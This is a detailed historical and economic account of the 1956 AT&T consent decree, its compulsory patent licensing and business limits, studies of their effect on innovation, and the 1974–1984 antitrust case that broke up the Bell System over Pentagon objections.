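Bernard Strassburg, a staff lawyer, wrote the new draft. It described the FCC's authority over telephone rates and the reductions the FCC had negotiated. In one paragraph, Strassburg acknowledged that the FCC did not know whether Western's prices were as low as they would be in a competitive market. In another, he wrote that the commission's powers depended on its resources, and implied that it did not have enough. The commissioners deleted both paragraphs and told the Justice Department that separating Western was not essential.

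Those paragraphs concerned the main issue in the case. The government had sued because it thought Western's prices escaped effective regulation, and the FCC, which regulated the Bell System, could not show otherwise. The commission had also been friendly to AT&T in other disputes. In 1951 it made an initial ruling for the company against the maker of the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece for privacy. An appeals court later overturned the FCC's position. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, the commission said in the early 1970s that it could not regulate Western's pricing effectively.

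By then it was too late to affect the settlement. In 1956 the Justice Department could cite two other parts of the government that saw no need for a breakup. AT&T had lobbied both and had written the Defense Department's argument.

### The exchange

The two sides agreed on terms by early December 1955. The government gave up all the structural relief it had asked for in 1949, so AT&T kept Western, and Western kept its half of Bell Labs. But the government obtained compulsory licensing, free of charge for about 8,600 existing patents and at reasonable royalties for later ones. The agreement also set a limit that the complaint had not sought, restricting AT&T to regulated communications services and Western to making the kinds of equipment that the Bell System used, apart from work for the government.

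The limit was meant to keep AT&T from using its regulated business and its manufacturing arm to take over other industries, since the government could not separate the two. Barnes called the result "a major compromise." Business Week explained in March 1956 that the government had to drop the idea of splitting Western to get the patent relief it thought would weaken AT&T's position. In return for access to AT&T's technology, the government left the telephone equipment monopoly largely as it was.

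The terms seem to have done AT&T little harm in 1956. The one subsidiary it had to sell, Westrex, made sound equipment for movies and had sales of about $15 million a year, roughly 1 percent of Western Electric's. AT&T already licensed its patents fairly liberally. Its managers did not consider exclusion from the computer business very significant at the time, though they later changed their minds. Because the court entered the decree before anyone had testified, the Clayton Act also protected AT&T from private plaintiffs' use of it.

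Cleo Craig, by then AT&T's president, called the terms "severe." He also said that the long-standing relationships among manufacturing, research and telephone service were in the public interest and remained intact. *IBM, AT&T Agree to Release Patents; RCA Licensing Setup May Be Next*, published in the trade magazine Broadcasting-Telecasting on January 30, 1956, included his statement and Brownell's prediction that the judgment would expand the electronics industry.

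### The hearing and the House investigation

The New Jersey court approved the decree on January 24, 1956, after a hearing whose transcript is six pages long. The judge said he could "unhesitatingly accept the recommendation of the Attorney General" that the decree was in the public interest. He did not ask why the government had abandoned the breakup, and no law then required the government to explain.

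The judge's only substantive question was whether AT&T would have to give its patent licensees a general explanation of its know-how, as well as drawings and specifications. The government's lawyer said yes, and AT&T's lawyers said nothing, although they read the decree differently. The text supports AT&T's reading, since it defines the technical information as manufacturing drawings and specifications and never mentions general know-how. The judge therefore seems to have signed the decree believing that it gave competitors more than it did. Emanuel Celler, the Democratic chairman of the House subcommittee, later told AT&T's counsel that their silence was close to "deception on the court."

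The House Select Committee on Small Business' *Distribution Problems* (1956) records members of a small business subcommittee examining the justification for the settlement on March 29, 1956, nine weeks after the hearing. Celler's antitrust subcommittee held 17 days of hearings on AT&T between March and May 1958, published in the House Judiciary Committee's *Consent decree program of the Department of Justice* (1958). Its 379-page report, issued in January 1959, also covered a consent decree on oil pipelines.

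The Justice Department refused to hand over its files on the settlement or to answer specific questions. The subcommittee called the extent of the withholding "unparalleled in the committee's experience" and concluded that the department wanted to hide embarrassing facts. It reconstructed the events from the files of AT&T, Western, the Defense Department and the FCC. One day after AT&T made an oral request, the Defense Department gave the company the same material it had given Congress, including letters between the secretary of defense and the attorney general.

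Celler was a Democrat investigating a Republican administration, and the subcommittee's harshest judgments, such as the accusation against Brownell, go beyond what the documents can prove. Its account of the lobbying is harder to dismiss, because Price's memorandum was AT&T's own record and anyone could compare the company's draft with the letter that Charles Wilson signed.

AT&T defended itself by arguing for the merits of an integrated Bell System, as Craig had in 1956 and Leroy Wilson in 1949. Furman later added that AT&T had little to gain from running Sandia except the government's goodwill, and that the Justice Department had pursued the suit anyway. These points address the charge that AT&T took up weapons work as a bargaining chip, but not the subcommittee's finding that the Defense Department had passed off AT&T's arguments as its own judgment.

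Some of the Justice Department's career lawyers never accepted the outcome. History of Computer Communications says they saw a chance in the early 1970s to win in court what political appointees had conceded in private. By December 1973, Business Week was reporting that the department had subpoenaed AT&T's documents again.

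## What the 1956 decree required and what it did to innovation

AT&T's two main concessions in the 1956 decree were to license its patents and accept a limit on its businesses. Economists have since found that the patent licensing modestly increased invention, almost entirely in industries where AT&T sold nothing. Invention in telephone equipment, the subject of the lawsuit, increased little or not at all.

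### Free patents and paid ones

Writers on the decree disagree about whether AT&T could charge for its patents. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, treat every patent that AT&T held in 1956 as free. Biunno (1981), the judge who interpreted the decree 25 years later in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*, wrote that licensees owed reasonable royalties, apart from some narrow exceptions. Each description fits part of the decree, because the fee depended mainly on the date of the patent. Iardella's book on Western Electric reprints the text.

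| Bell System patents | Applicant | Royalty |
|---|---|---|
| Issued before January 24, 1956 | Anyone except GE, RCA and Westinghouse | None |
| Issued before January 24, 1956 | GE, RCA and Westinghouse | Reasonable, or none while the company licensed its own older patents to AT&T for free |
| Issued later | Anyone | Reasonable |

Strictly, the royalty-free group consisted of older patents covered by the B-2 agreements, new cross-licenses that AT&T had signed in July 1932 with GE, RCA and Westinghouse, its former partners in the radio patent pool. Older patents outside those agreements carried a royalty, as did the patents of a subsidiary, Teletypesetter. But the agreements covered nearly all the older patents. Working from a list in the 1958 House hearings, Watzinger and colleagues counted 7,820 affected patents, or 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force. Broadcasting Telecasting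 had reported 8,600.

Patents then lasted 17 years from the date of issue, so the last royalty-free ones had expired by early 1973. Every Bell patent still in force when Biunno wrote carried a royalty, which probably explains his summary.

Companies that applied for licenses, even free ones, had to license their own patents to AT&T and Western Electric for telephone equipment and for the tools and materials used to make it. AT&T had to pay reasonable royalties for these licenses. Unless the patent owner consented, no license in either direction covered inventions made more than five years after the license took effect, though an applicant could request a new one.

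For the patents that carried a fee, AT&T named a royalty. If AT&T and the applicant could not agree within 90 days, either could ask the New Jersey court to set one, and AT&T had to prove that its own figure was reasonable. Companies could still use this procedure in 1980, when the court heard a request for interim terms from a company seeking licenses to patents on modems, the devices that let computers communicate over telephone lines. The decree also stopped AT&T from charging similar licensees different rates, restricting what licensees made, or selling a patent to someone who would not honor the same terms.

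A patent is already public, unlike a trade secret or an AI model's weights, so licensing it grants only the right to use the invention. The decree therefore also required AT&T to share manufacturing information. A licensee could request drawings and specifications for a piece of equipment's parts, materials, assembly, wiring and acceptance tests. AT&T could charge for copying them and for a fair share of the development cost, and could require the licensee to keep them confidential. The duty covered only equipment that Western made for the Bell companies. Foreign companies could license the patents, but only licensees based in the United States and free of foreign control could request the manufacturing information.

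### The limit on AT&T's businesses

The decree limited AT&T to services whose charges were subject to public regulation, and it gave Western three years to leave any line of manufacturing that did not serve the Bell companies. The exceptions included government work, directory advertising, experiments with new communications services and the artificial larynx, a device for people who have lost the use of their own. AT&T also needed the court's permission to buy another maker of communications equipment.

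These limits had no expiry date, but the government could ask the court for different terms if a substantial number of states stopped regulating telephone charges. The decree did little about the overcharging that the government had alleged in 1949. It required Western to keep accounts that let others work out the cost of what it sold to the Bell companies, and it barred AT&T from collecting patent royalties from Western on that equipment.

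AT&T kept building computers for its own use. According to Iardella, the programming technique in the Bell System's electronic switching system, introduced in 1963, came from large computers. Western's largest subsidiary, Teletype, made data communications equipment, which the military used in the SAGE air defense network. But Western could not have sold a bank a general-purpose computer, because that was not telephone equipment. AT&T, which had the transistor and a research laboratory of 10,000 people in 1955, stayed out of the commercial computer business for almost three decades.

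The boundary became harder to draw as customers began to connect computers by telephone. In 1980 the FCC told AT&T to sell terminals and data services through a separate subsidiary, in competition with other suppliers and without the usual published tariffs. The Justice Department thought this would violate the 1956 decree, because it read the decree's phrase "subject to public regulation" to mean that AT&T had filed a tariff for the item. AT&T risked violating either the FCC's order or the decree, so it asked the court to interpret the decree.

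Biunno ruled for AT&T in September 1981. He reasoned that the FCC kept full authority over the charges even if it chose to rely on competition to hold them down. To show how odd the decree's limits had become, he noted that AT&T could offer a smoke alarm that called the fire department over the telephone network, but perhaps not one that only made a noise in the house. Newspaper publishers, alarm companies, data processors and Motorola took part in the proceeding, and most of the outside parties warned that AT&T would overwhelm its competitors. Biunno replied that the only question before him was what the decree meant.

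Unix is the best-known product of this limit. Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie began writing the operating system at Bell Labs in 1969. AT&T's lawyers thought that selling software would take the company outside regulated communications, so in the 1970s it provided universities with the source code, without support, for little more than the cost of the tape. Students learned from the code and improved it, and the University of California at Berkeley distributed its own version. Once AT&T was free to enter the computer business in 1984, it sold Unix commercially and raised the price.

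The decree's licensing clauses covered patents and manufacturing drawings but did not mention software, so AT&T could have kept the Unix code to itself, though people sometimes say the decree forced it to share. The ban on other businesses had removed AT&T's main reason to keep it, because the company could not earn much from a program it could not sell as a product.

### Measuring the effect of the free patents

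Watzinger and colleagues counted citations to Bell's patents to find out whether the patent release encouraged invention. An inventor who builds on an earlier patent has to cite it, even if it is free to use, so more citations suggest more inventions that build on Bell's patents.

Patents attract fewer citations as they age, so a simple before-and-after comparison could make the decree seem to have discouraged invention even if it encouraged it. Suppose that 100 Bell patents together received 20 citations a year before the decree and 15 a year afterward, while citations to 100 patents of the same age and type belonging to other companies fell from 20 a year to 12. Without the decree, citations to Bell's patents would presumably have fallen to 12 as well, so the decree added 3 citations a year, an increase of 3/12, or 25 percent. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate because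 it subtracts one change from the other: (15 − 20) − (12 − 20) = 3.

For the main comparison, the economists used only patents issued before 1949, because AT&T could not have chosen those in response to the lawsuit. They matched 4,533 of these 4,731 patents to 70,180 control patents from the same year and technology class, with the same number of citations before the suit began. From 1949 to 1954 the two groups received almost the same number of citations each year.

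According to the regression, citations by other companies to Bell's patents fell from 17.9 per 100 patents a year in 1949–1954 to 13.5 in 1955–1960, while citations to the control patents fell from 18.3 to 11.9. Without the decree, citations to Bell's patents would have fallen to 11.5, so the decree added 2.0 citations per 100 patents a year, or 17 percent. The standard error is 0.6 citations, so the plausible range is wide, from about 7 to 28 percent.

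The 17 percent increase was small in absolute terms because it started from a low base. If the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents, the decree produced 938 extra citations in six years. The working paper's upper bound for the value of the additional patents is $5.7 billion in today's dollars, which assumes that nobody would have made any of these inventions without access to the Bell patent.

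In the published article, which has the same title as the working paper, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) report a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. The article's upper bound is $5.8 billion, according to a summary by the American Economic Association, *Antitrust and innovation* (2021). In the article's main chart, citations to Bell's patents diverge from the controls in 1956, not 1955 as in the working paper, and the gap closes in 1960 or 1961, roughly when the patents in the sample expired.

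An effect that began in 1955 would predate the decree, but AT&T had proposed compulsory licensing in mid-1954, and some companies may have heard about it. AT&T itself seems to have planned for licensing. Starting in the first half of 1955, patents it had applied for in 1953 took longer to issue than other companies' patents, possibly because AT&T was delaying them past the cutoff for free licensing so that it could charge for them.

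Investors do not seem to have considered the terms costly. In early 1954, as AT&T and the attorney general discussed a settlement, AT&T's shares rose about 11 percent relative to the other companies in the Dow Jones index. The decree's announcement had no lasting effect on the price.

### Who used the patents

Young and small inventors and companies accounted for about 70 percent of the increase in citations to Bell patents, but only a third of the citations. The study put an inventor or company in this group if its first patent was less than ten years old and it had fewer than ten patents before 1949. The group's citations rose by 32 percent. Everyone else's rose by 6 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Start-up companies alone contributed half of the increase.

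The likely reason is that new companies had less bargaining power. Before the decree, AT&T usually charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of net sales, with lower rates for companies that offered patents in return. A large electronics company could make that trade, but a new one had little that AT&T wanted and could not be sure of getting a license at all until the decree gave it a right to one.

Departures from Bell Labs could have produced the same pattern. Gordon Teal left for Texas Instruments in 1953, and William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, started his own company in 1956. If people like them took their knowledge along, Bell's patents would have gained citations even without a decree. The study identified 4,477 inventors who had worked for Bell and later patented for someone else, along with their co-inventors. Citations from this group fell relative to the controls, and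 the whole increase came from people with no connection to Bell.

GE, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT, which accounted for 12 percent of all the citations, already had access to Bell's patents. If a general boom in electronics had drawn attention to Bell's technologies, these four companies should have cited the patents more as well, but they did not. The decree also kept AT&T out of other industries, so companies might have invested more simply because AT&T could no longer become a competitor. The four companies gained that protection too, and their citations did not change. This test does not completely separate the effects of the decree's two terms, however, because a start-up might have cared more about the protection.

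### Why licensing failed in telephone equipment

About 42 percent of the released patents had their most likely use in telephone and telegraph equipment, but almost none of the extra citations came from patents in that field. The increase was smaller for technologies closer to telephone manufacturing. Young and small companies increased their citations outside communications, but hardly at all within it.

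Manufacturers that could use Bell patents for free still needed customers, and the Bell companies were by far the largest buyers of telephone equipment. They had no reason to stop buying from Western once the government dropped its demand for competitive bidding. The decree reserved the government's right to ask that Western sell to independent telephone companies on fair terms, but it had no matching provision to open the Bell companies' purchasing to other manufacturers.

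Manufacturers also could not sell directly to households. According to History of Computer Communications, Bell tariffs had prohibited customers since 1911 from attaching any equipment that the telephone company did not supply. AT&T applied the rule even to a plastic cover on the telephone book in a public booth. Under this rule, customers could not legally connect a licensee's telephone, even if it was better.

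Barnes said in May 1954 that licensing at reasonable rates would be "only good window dressing," because Western's position was already so strong that competitors could not catch up. A witness told Congress that the right to manufacture was useless with "no market in which you can sell the product." Barnes signed the decree anyway because he thought confining AT&T to a regulated business would be enough to prevent excessive prices.

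The citation evidence is consistent with Barnes's earlier opinion, but the comparison between industries assumes that free patents would have helped telephone inventors as much as others if the market had been open. Telephony might instead have had fewer good ideas left, although Bell's own telephone patenting showed no sign of slowing. Later evidence also suggests that the closed market held back innovation. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022), Watzinger and Schnitzer found that innovation in telecommunications increased after the government separated the local companies from AT&T in 1984.

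### The transistor and the seized German patents

AT&T had licensed its most valuable invention, the transistor, before the decree. In 1952, three years into the lawsuit, it offered licenses to companies that paid a $25,000 advance on royalties, and dozens did. Bell Labs then held a nine-day symposium to teach them how to make transistors. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger found in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* that the transistor spread much faster once the licensing and teaching began, including into unrelated technologies, and that a later cut in royalties did not speed this up further.

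Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said that the 1949 lawsuit allowed the independent semiconductor industry "to really get started." His account fits the 1952 licenses better than the 1956 decree. The lawsuit could deserve some credit, since a company accused of withholding patents had a reason to appear generous. But the decree's free licenses should not be credited with creating the semiconductor industry, because the licenses that mattered most cost money and came with instruction.

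The best earlier evidence on compulsory licensing comes from the First World War. Under the Trading with the Enemy Act, the US government took over German-owned patents and licensed them to American companies. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena 2012) used data on nearly 130,000 inventions to compare fields of chemistry in which Americans obtained these licenses with fields in which they did not. American invention rose by 20 percent in the licensed fields.

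Using a similar method, Watzinger and colleagues counted all new patents, not just citations, in 6,276 narrow technology categories. Categories that contained a released Bell patent gained about 25 percent more patent applications from other companies in 1955–1960 than similar categories without one, and the gain continued through the 1960s. The increase was smaller in communications. This result is less convincing than the citation result because the categories began to diverge in 1953, before AT&T had offered any compulsory licenses. The transistor licenses could explain part of the early rise.

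Estimates from other settings vary widely. Galasso and Schankerman found a 50 percent increase in follow-on invention after courts invalidated patents, but companies seldom go to court over unimportant patents. Sampat and Williams found no effect for gene patents. The Bell figure is between these two and close to the German one.

### Objections to the evidence

The decree guaranteed companies a license to Bell's patents and made the older ones free. It seems to have changed little for large companies, because Bell already licensed widely at modest rates, and the study found a smaller effect on companies that already had a Bell license. The terms for new patents also hardly changed, since AT&T charged about the same royalties after 1956 as before. The start-ups that benefited were the companies that AT&T's voluntary policy had served worst.

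Citations are an imperfect measure of innovation. Patent examiners add some of them, and many useful products never involve a patent. The Patent Office began printing citations only in February 1947, so the matching depends on about two years of citation history. An inventor without a license may also hesitate to cite a patent that he might be infringing. The decree removed that worry, so some of the increase may come from inventors citing patents they would otherwise have used without citing. The comparison with GE and RCA cannot rule this out, since both already had licenses and no reason to avoid citing the patents. The count of all patents avoids this problem, but its increase started early, as described above. It seems reasonable to believe that invention increased, but the 17 percent estimate is much less certain.

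The most serious objection to releasing patents is that a company that expects to lose its next ones may do less research. AT&T did not respond that way. Bell Labs' staff grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960 and 15,000 in 1965, and its patenting stayed only slightly below what the growth of other companies in the same fields would have predicted. Bell built on its own older patents somewhat less than before, but not by enough to cancel the gain elsewhere.

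AT&T was an unusual company, though. As a regulated monopoly, it could pay for research partly through telephone rates, whether or not the patents earned anything. It was not competing in the industries that gained, and it could charge for everything it patented after the decree. Bell's research did shift, with a larger share of its patents going to communications, the only field in which AT&T could still use them commercially. Inventions in other fields may have been lost as a result. The limit on AT&T's businesses more likely caused this than the licensing did.

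The German case is evidence about companies that did have to compete. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found 28 percent more invention in Germany, where the owners of the seized patents worked, in the fields with compulsory licensing. They think the true effect may have been larger, because wartime demand had led the Americans to license patents in fields that were otherwise less promising. New competition may have pushed the German companies to invent, but they had lost their patents in a war and had no reason to expect to lose them again every few years. Neither case shows what would happen if a government regularly released the patents of its most successful companies.

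### The IBM and RCA decrees

On January 25, 1956, one day after the AT&T decree, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York entered the *IBM 1956 Consent Decree* (1956). The Justice Department had sued IBM in 1952, alleging that it controlled 90 percent of the American market for tabulating machines, the punched-card equipment that businesses used before computers. IBM had only rented out these machines. The decree required it to sell them as well, and to license its patents without discrimination.

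Because IBM had to sell its machines, customers who owned one could resell it or hire someone else to maintain it, which let other companies do business with IBM's customers. The AT&T decree gave Bell's licensees patents but no access to telephone buyers.

The 1954 suit against RCA was about its patent licenses. RCA offered its radio and television patents as a package, and a manufacturer paid for all of them even if it used only some. RCA settled in 1958 and, among other concessions, put its color television patents into a royalty-free pool. Its licensees could sell their sets to anyone, so they did not face the barrier that kept Bell's licensees out of the telephone business.

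Because the three decrees came so close together, some of the increase in electronics patents could be due to IBM's or RCA's technology. Watzinger and colleagues repeated their analysis without patents that cited either company, and the estimate stayed at 2.0 extra citations per 100 Bell patents a year. No comparable study has measured what the IBM and RCA decrees did on their own.

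## The second AT&T case and the Pentagon's objections, 1974 to 1984

The free patent licenses of 1956 did not open the market for telephone equipment, and on November 20, 1974, the Justice Department sued AT&T again. The Defense Department again objected that a breakup would endanger the country. This time it lost, and on January 1, 1984, AT&T gave up its 22 local telephone companies.

### The 1974 complaint

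The 1949 suit had been about equipment, but by 1974 AT&T also had rivals in telephone service. Companies such as MCI carried calls between cities on their own microwave links, and other manufacturers sold telephones and switchboards directly to customers. Both kinds of rival needed the Bell System's local networks, because MCI's calls had to begin and end on a local line and a telephone was useless if the local company refused to connect it.

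The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* accused AT&T of using the local networks to obstruct these rivals. The Bell System served 82 percent of the country's telephones and collected about 90 percent of the revenue from private lines, the circuits that large customers leased between fixed points. Bolling's *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (1983) recounts MCI's grievances. MCI's customers had to dial 22 digits to make a call, and MCI thought the local companies overcharged it for poor connections.

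The government also repeated its charge from 1949. In 1973 Western Electric sold $6.2 billion of its $7.0 billion of output to the Bell System, which still bought nearly all its equipment from Western. The department's career lawyers, who had disliked the 1956 settlement from the start, saw this as good evidence that it had failed. The department therefore asked again that AT&T sell Western and that Western be split into competing parts. It added a new demand, that AT&T separate some or all of its long-distance department from some or all of the local companies.

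The case moved slowly, with pretrial discovery stopped for more than thirty months of the first three and a half years. Greene, who took over the case in 1978, made the two sides write down their contentions in successively narrower statements, which divided the case into 82 disputes. The trial opened on January 15, 1981, five days before Ronald Reagan became president, and Greene then paused it for six weeks so the parties could try to settle. They failed, partly because the new administration had not yet decided who was responsible for the case.

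### The Pentagon's argument

Reports of a possible settlement prompted the new secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, to intervene. On February 21 he wrote to Attorney General William French Smith that the command of American nuclear weapons depended on AT&T's network, and asked the Justice Department not to accept any divestiture that would disrupt the parts essential to defense. He went further before the Senate Armed Services Committee, testifying that he had urged "very strongly that the suit be dismissed." On April 8 his deputy, Frank Carlucci, wrote to William Baxter, the new head of the Antitrust Division, requesting dismissal.

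Lawyers and communications specialists at the Defense Department set out the full argument in a study dated June 30, 1981. The military leased most of its long-distance circuits within the United States from AT&T. The Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, used such circuits for three command systems linking its headquarters to every base where crews waited for orders. If a circuit failed, AT&T alone was responsible for finding the fault, rerouting the traffic and making the repair, and it had planned for emergencies with the military. The study argued that separate companies would have little reason to do this planning together and that no contract could make them do it as well as AT&T did. It predicted "a serious short-term effect, and a lethal long-term effect."

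This was a better argument than the one in Charles Wilson's 1953 letter. Wilson had defended weapons projects that did not need AT&T's local telephone companies, whereas the 1981 study was about the network that the suit would divide. The Defense Department's own staff wrote the study, although AT&T and other companies helped. The government could not realistically build a second national network for itself, and in October 1981 Reagan said that command communications had to be "foolproof."

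But the network had never had a single owner. About 1,705 independent telephone companies served the other 18 percent of telephones, and the Bell System connected with them by agreement. The Pentagon could reply that AT&T dominated those arrangements and set the technical standards that everyone else followed. That supports having a strong coordinator, but it doesn't establish that the coordinator had to own the local networks.

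### Why the objection failed

In 1953 the secretary of defense had appealed to an attorney general who already wanted to end the first case. In 1981 Smith and his deputy had withdrawn from the second case because of past connections with AT&T, which left the decision to Baxter, a law professor from Stanford. Baxter told reporters on April 9 that he would take the Pentagon's view seriously, "but I do not intend to fold up my tent," and promised to "litigate it to the eyeballs." The next day he said that any divestiture the Justice Department requested would take the military's concerns into account.

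Baxter's resolve came from a theory about regulation. Regulators limited what AT&T could earn from local service, which gave it a reason to use its local monopoly to favor its long-distance and equipment businesses. It could also shift costs to local service. If AT&T spent $1 million developing a product for a competitive market and recorded it as a local service cost, regulators would let it recover the $1 million through telephone rates. AT&T could then recover the money again by selling the product at the market price, which had to be high enough to cover its competitors' full costs. Rules against such conduct leave the incentive in place, and regulators struggle to check the accounts. Separating the regulated monopoly from the other businesses removes the incentive.

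The trial also made it difficult for the government to drop the case quietly. The first case had ended in 1956 before anyone testified, but by the summer of 1981 the government had presented its whole case in public. AT&T then introduced the Pentagon's study as evidence. Greene at first criticized the Defense Department for working with the defendant, but after a separate hearing he admitted the study because it reflected views the department had long held. On September 11 he refused AT&T's request to dismiss the case, so the company faced a real prospect of losing.

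AT&T's directors authorized settlement talks before the end of the year. The company stood to gain from a new decree, which could free it from the 1956 limit on its businesses. Once AT&T accepted a breakup, the Pentagon was trying to keep the company whole after the company had stopped insisting on it. On January 6, 1982, AT&T's chairman, Charles Brown, assured Weinberger that the agreement would provide for national security, and two days later Brown and Baxter announced it.

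### The 1982 decree and its security clauses

AT&T gave up the local companies and kept Long Lines, Western and Bell Labs. The local companies held about $115 billion of AT&T's $150 billion in assets, according to American Heritage's *Breaking the Connection* (1985). They became seven regional companies, which had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms. They could not offer long-distance or information services or make equipment. In return, the government agreed to cancel the 1956 decree, which let AT&T enter the computer business.

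The parties tried to avoid the public review that the Tunney Act requires. They filed the agreement in New Jersey as a change to the 1956 decree, and Judge Biunno approved it three days later. Greene called the parties' reasoning "disingenuous" at best. Biunno then transferred the case to Washington at the parties' request, and Greene combined it with his own. Greene opened the agreement to public comment, which gave the Defense Department another chance to object.

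The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) contains one sentence on national security. It required the local companies to provide, through a centralized organization, "a single point of contact" for national security and emergency preparedness. The next paragraph, which does not mention defense, required AT&T, Western and Bell Labs to give the local companies priority in research, manufacturing and other support until September 1, 1987. This protected the military indirectly by ensuring that the companies running the local networks could still call on the engineers and factories that had built them.

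In its comments of April 20, 1982, the Defense Department reluctantly accepted the breakup but objected that the contact had no guaranteed staff or authority and that the agreement did not define an emergency. The Justice Department gave these objections about a third of a page in a 142-page response. It declined to discuss them because the Defense Department, as part of the government, was part of the plaintiff.

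Greene was more receptive. He agreed that the decree did not commit resources to the contact, settle how to pay for it or give it power to direct the local companies, and said he would check all three when AT&T filed its reorganization plan. He was also suspicious of the Pentagon. He retold the story of the 1953 letter in his opinion and concluded that AT&T's past cooperation with the Justice and Defense Departments did not inspire confidence. He therefore approved the decree only with new terms that let him enforce it on his own initiative and required his consent to the reorganization plan. The Pentagon's 1953 favor to AT&T thus became one reason for close judicial supervision in 1982, which also gave the Pentagon a judge who would follow up its complaints.

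### Bellcore

The plan AT&T filed in December 1982 created a central organization, owned equally by the seven regional companies, with almost 9,000 employees from AT&T's headquarters, Western and Bell Labs. The organization became Bell Communications Research, or Bellcore. Most of its staff did engineering and other work that the decree allowed the local companies to share.

A group within Bellcore, with offices in New Jersey and Washington, served as the security contact. It ran a 24-hour alert center linked to a center in each local company, drew up emergency plans, and could speed up installation and repairs, including work that involved other carriers. Bolling describes how the plan dealt with Greene's three concerns. Contracts with the local companies let the group assign their staff and equipment in a crisis. The regional companies had to fund the group at the level Bellcore's chief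 executive thought necessary, and they could not withdraw the money. The Defense Department asked for five further changes, including clearer authority over the local companies, and AT&T added them to the plan. The military had said in 1981 that no contract could replace common ownership, but by 1983 it was relying on these contracts.

AT&T's competitors attacked the size of the organization, which would cost about $700 million a year. They suspected that AT&T would use it to keep control of the local companies. The president of a computer industry association asked Greene to limit it to defense and emergency work, but Greene kept it as planned. He approved the whole reorganization, with changes, in the summer of 1983; final approval came on August 5, according to the Congressional Research Service (1984).

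### Defense communications after the breakup

The breakup caused immediate trouble for the military. *Learning to Live With Divestiture* (Rudigier, 1985), written at the Army War College, reported that the wait for new long-distance service rose from 30 days to 160. The Defense Department had neither the staff nor the procedures to deal with many suppliers, and the companies were short of staff too. The breakup was not the only cause, since a separate FCC ruling that took effect in 1983 barred AT&T's long-distance business from supplying the equipment on customers' premises, so a base would have needed more than one supplier anyway.

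The government rebuilt some of the coordination itself. Reagan had created NSTAC, an advisory committee of up to 30 industry executives, in September 1982, and NSTAC lists the loss of AT&T as a single contact first among the reasons for its existence. In April 1984 he ordered the creation of a National Coordinating Center, where representatives of twelve companies and industry bodies, including Bellcore, AT&T and MCI, worked alongside federal agencies. Company representatives had terminals connected to their own operating centers. The center helped in more than forty cases in its first year.

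Competition also had some military benefits. Rudigier thought that the growing number of satellite, cable and radio links made the network more robust, provided the systems could work together. The Defense Department found that it could still buy a complete circuit, with the equipment at both ends, from one supplier, although only AT&T, GTE and Western Union answered its first invitation.

The more lasting loss was probably the funding for facilities built to survive attack. As a regulated monopoly, AT&T had built many of them and added the cost to telephone rates. A company competing on price could not afford to do this, so Rudigier concluded that the government would have to pay for survivability. A later National Academies committee found that competition's effect on emergency preparedness varied from one market to another. The National Academies study also warned that optical fiber was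 concentrating traffic on fewer routes, which left fewer alternatives if someone cut a cable. New technology would have encouraged this concentration even without a breakup.

None of these accounts describes anything like the "lethal" effect the Pentagon predicted, but Rudigier was writing only sixteen months after the breakup, and no nuclear attack tested the network. The early evidence suggests that the Pentagon was right to be concerned but overstated the need for a single owner. Contracts and a federal coordinating office replaced much of what AT&T had done, though the change caused delays and cost public money.

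### Innovation after 1984

In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, Watzinger and Schnitzer used patents to estimate the breakup's effect on invention. They identified 232 narrow technology groups in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974, and compared them with 6,144 other groups from the same 75 branches of technology. Patent counts in the two sets moved together from 1970 until the early 1980s, then grew faster in Bell's fields.

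| Patents filed in 1982–1990 | Estimated change | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All American inventors, in Bell's fields | +19.0% | +7.0% to +31.1% |
| The same, without Bell and its successors | +20.8% | +7.7% to +34.0% |
| All American inventors, without software and data patents | +16.1% | +2.4% to +29.8% |
| Bell and its successors, all patents | −107 a year | −148 to −67 |
| Bell and its successors, highly cited patents | +16 a year | +13 to +19 |

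The first row amounts to 14.2 extra patents a year in each of the 75 branches, or 1,065 a year in all, about 2.6 percent of the patents that American inventors received. Companies that had patented something before 1981 produced 63 percent of the increase, so the closed market had apparently held back many inventors who were already in business.

Purchasing records support this explanation. Western's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986, and the number of companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

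For the last two rows, the economists estimated what Bell would have done if it had stayed whole, using a weighted mix of other companies whose combined patenting had followed Bell's before 1982. For total patents, the mix was 49 percent IBM, 40 percent Kodak and 11 percent General Electric. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this estimate, a shortfall equal to about 24 percent of Bell's average annual filings from 1970 to 1981. The heavy weight on IBM is a weakness because the government dropped its monopolization suit against IBM on the day of the AT&T settlement. If relief from that suit led IBM to invent more, the estimate exaggerates Bell's decline. The result for highly cited patents relies much less on IBM and suggests that Bell's successors gave up mostly minor inventions.

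Patenting could also have risen because a new federal appeals court for patent cases, established in 1982, made patents more attractive. But among 78 companies unrelated to Bell, those in telecommunications also raised their research spending from about 4 percent of sales to about 6 percent after the government announced the breakup, which suggests that more than patenting habits changed.

The estimate cannot separate the effect of the breakup from the effects of the other settlement terms, which required the local companies to treat all carriers equally and let AT&T enter new businesses. It also ends in 1990, so it covers the years when the harm to Bell Labs was likely to be smallest. AT&T's research budget was still growing in the late 1980s, and the company kept Bell Labs until 1996, when it spun off most of the laboratory with its equipment business. In ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking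 Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), Watzinger and Schnitzer themselves warned that a breakup can be enormously costly and makes sense only when a cheaper remedy would not work.

### Thirteen years under Judge Greene

Greene did far more than check that AT&T sold what it had promised to sell. In an April 1983 order, he wrote 162 pages on the boundaries of the areas where the local companies could carry calls. He gave the local companies the Bell name and the profitable Yellow Pages, hoping the income would hold down local rates, and he made AT&T license its patents to them royalty-free. He also barred AT&T from electronic publishing over its own lines for at least seven years.

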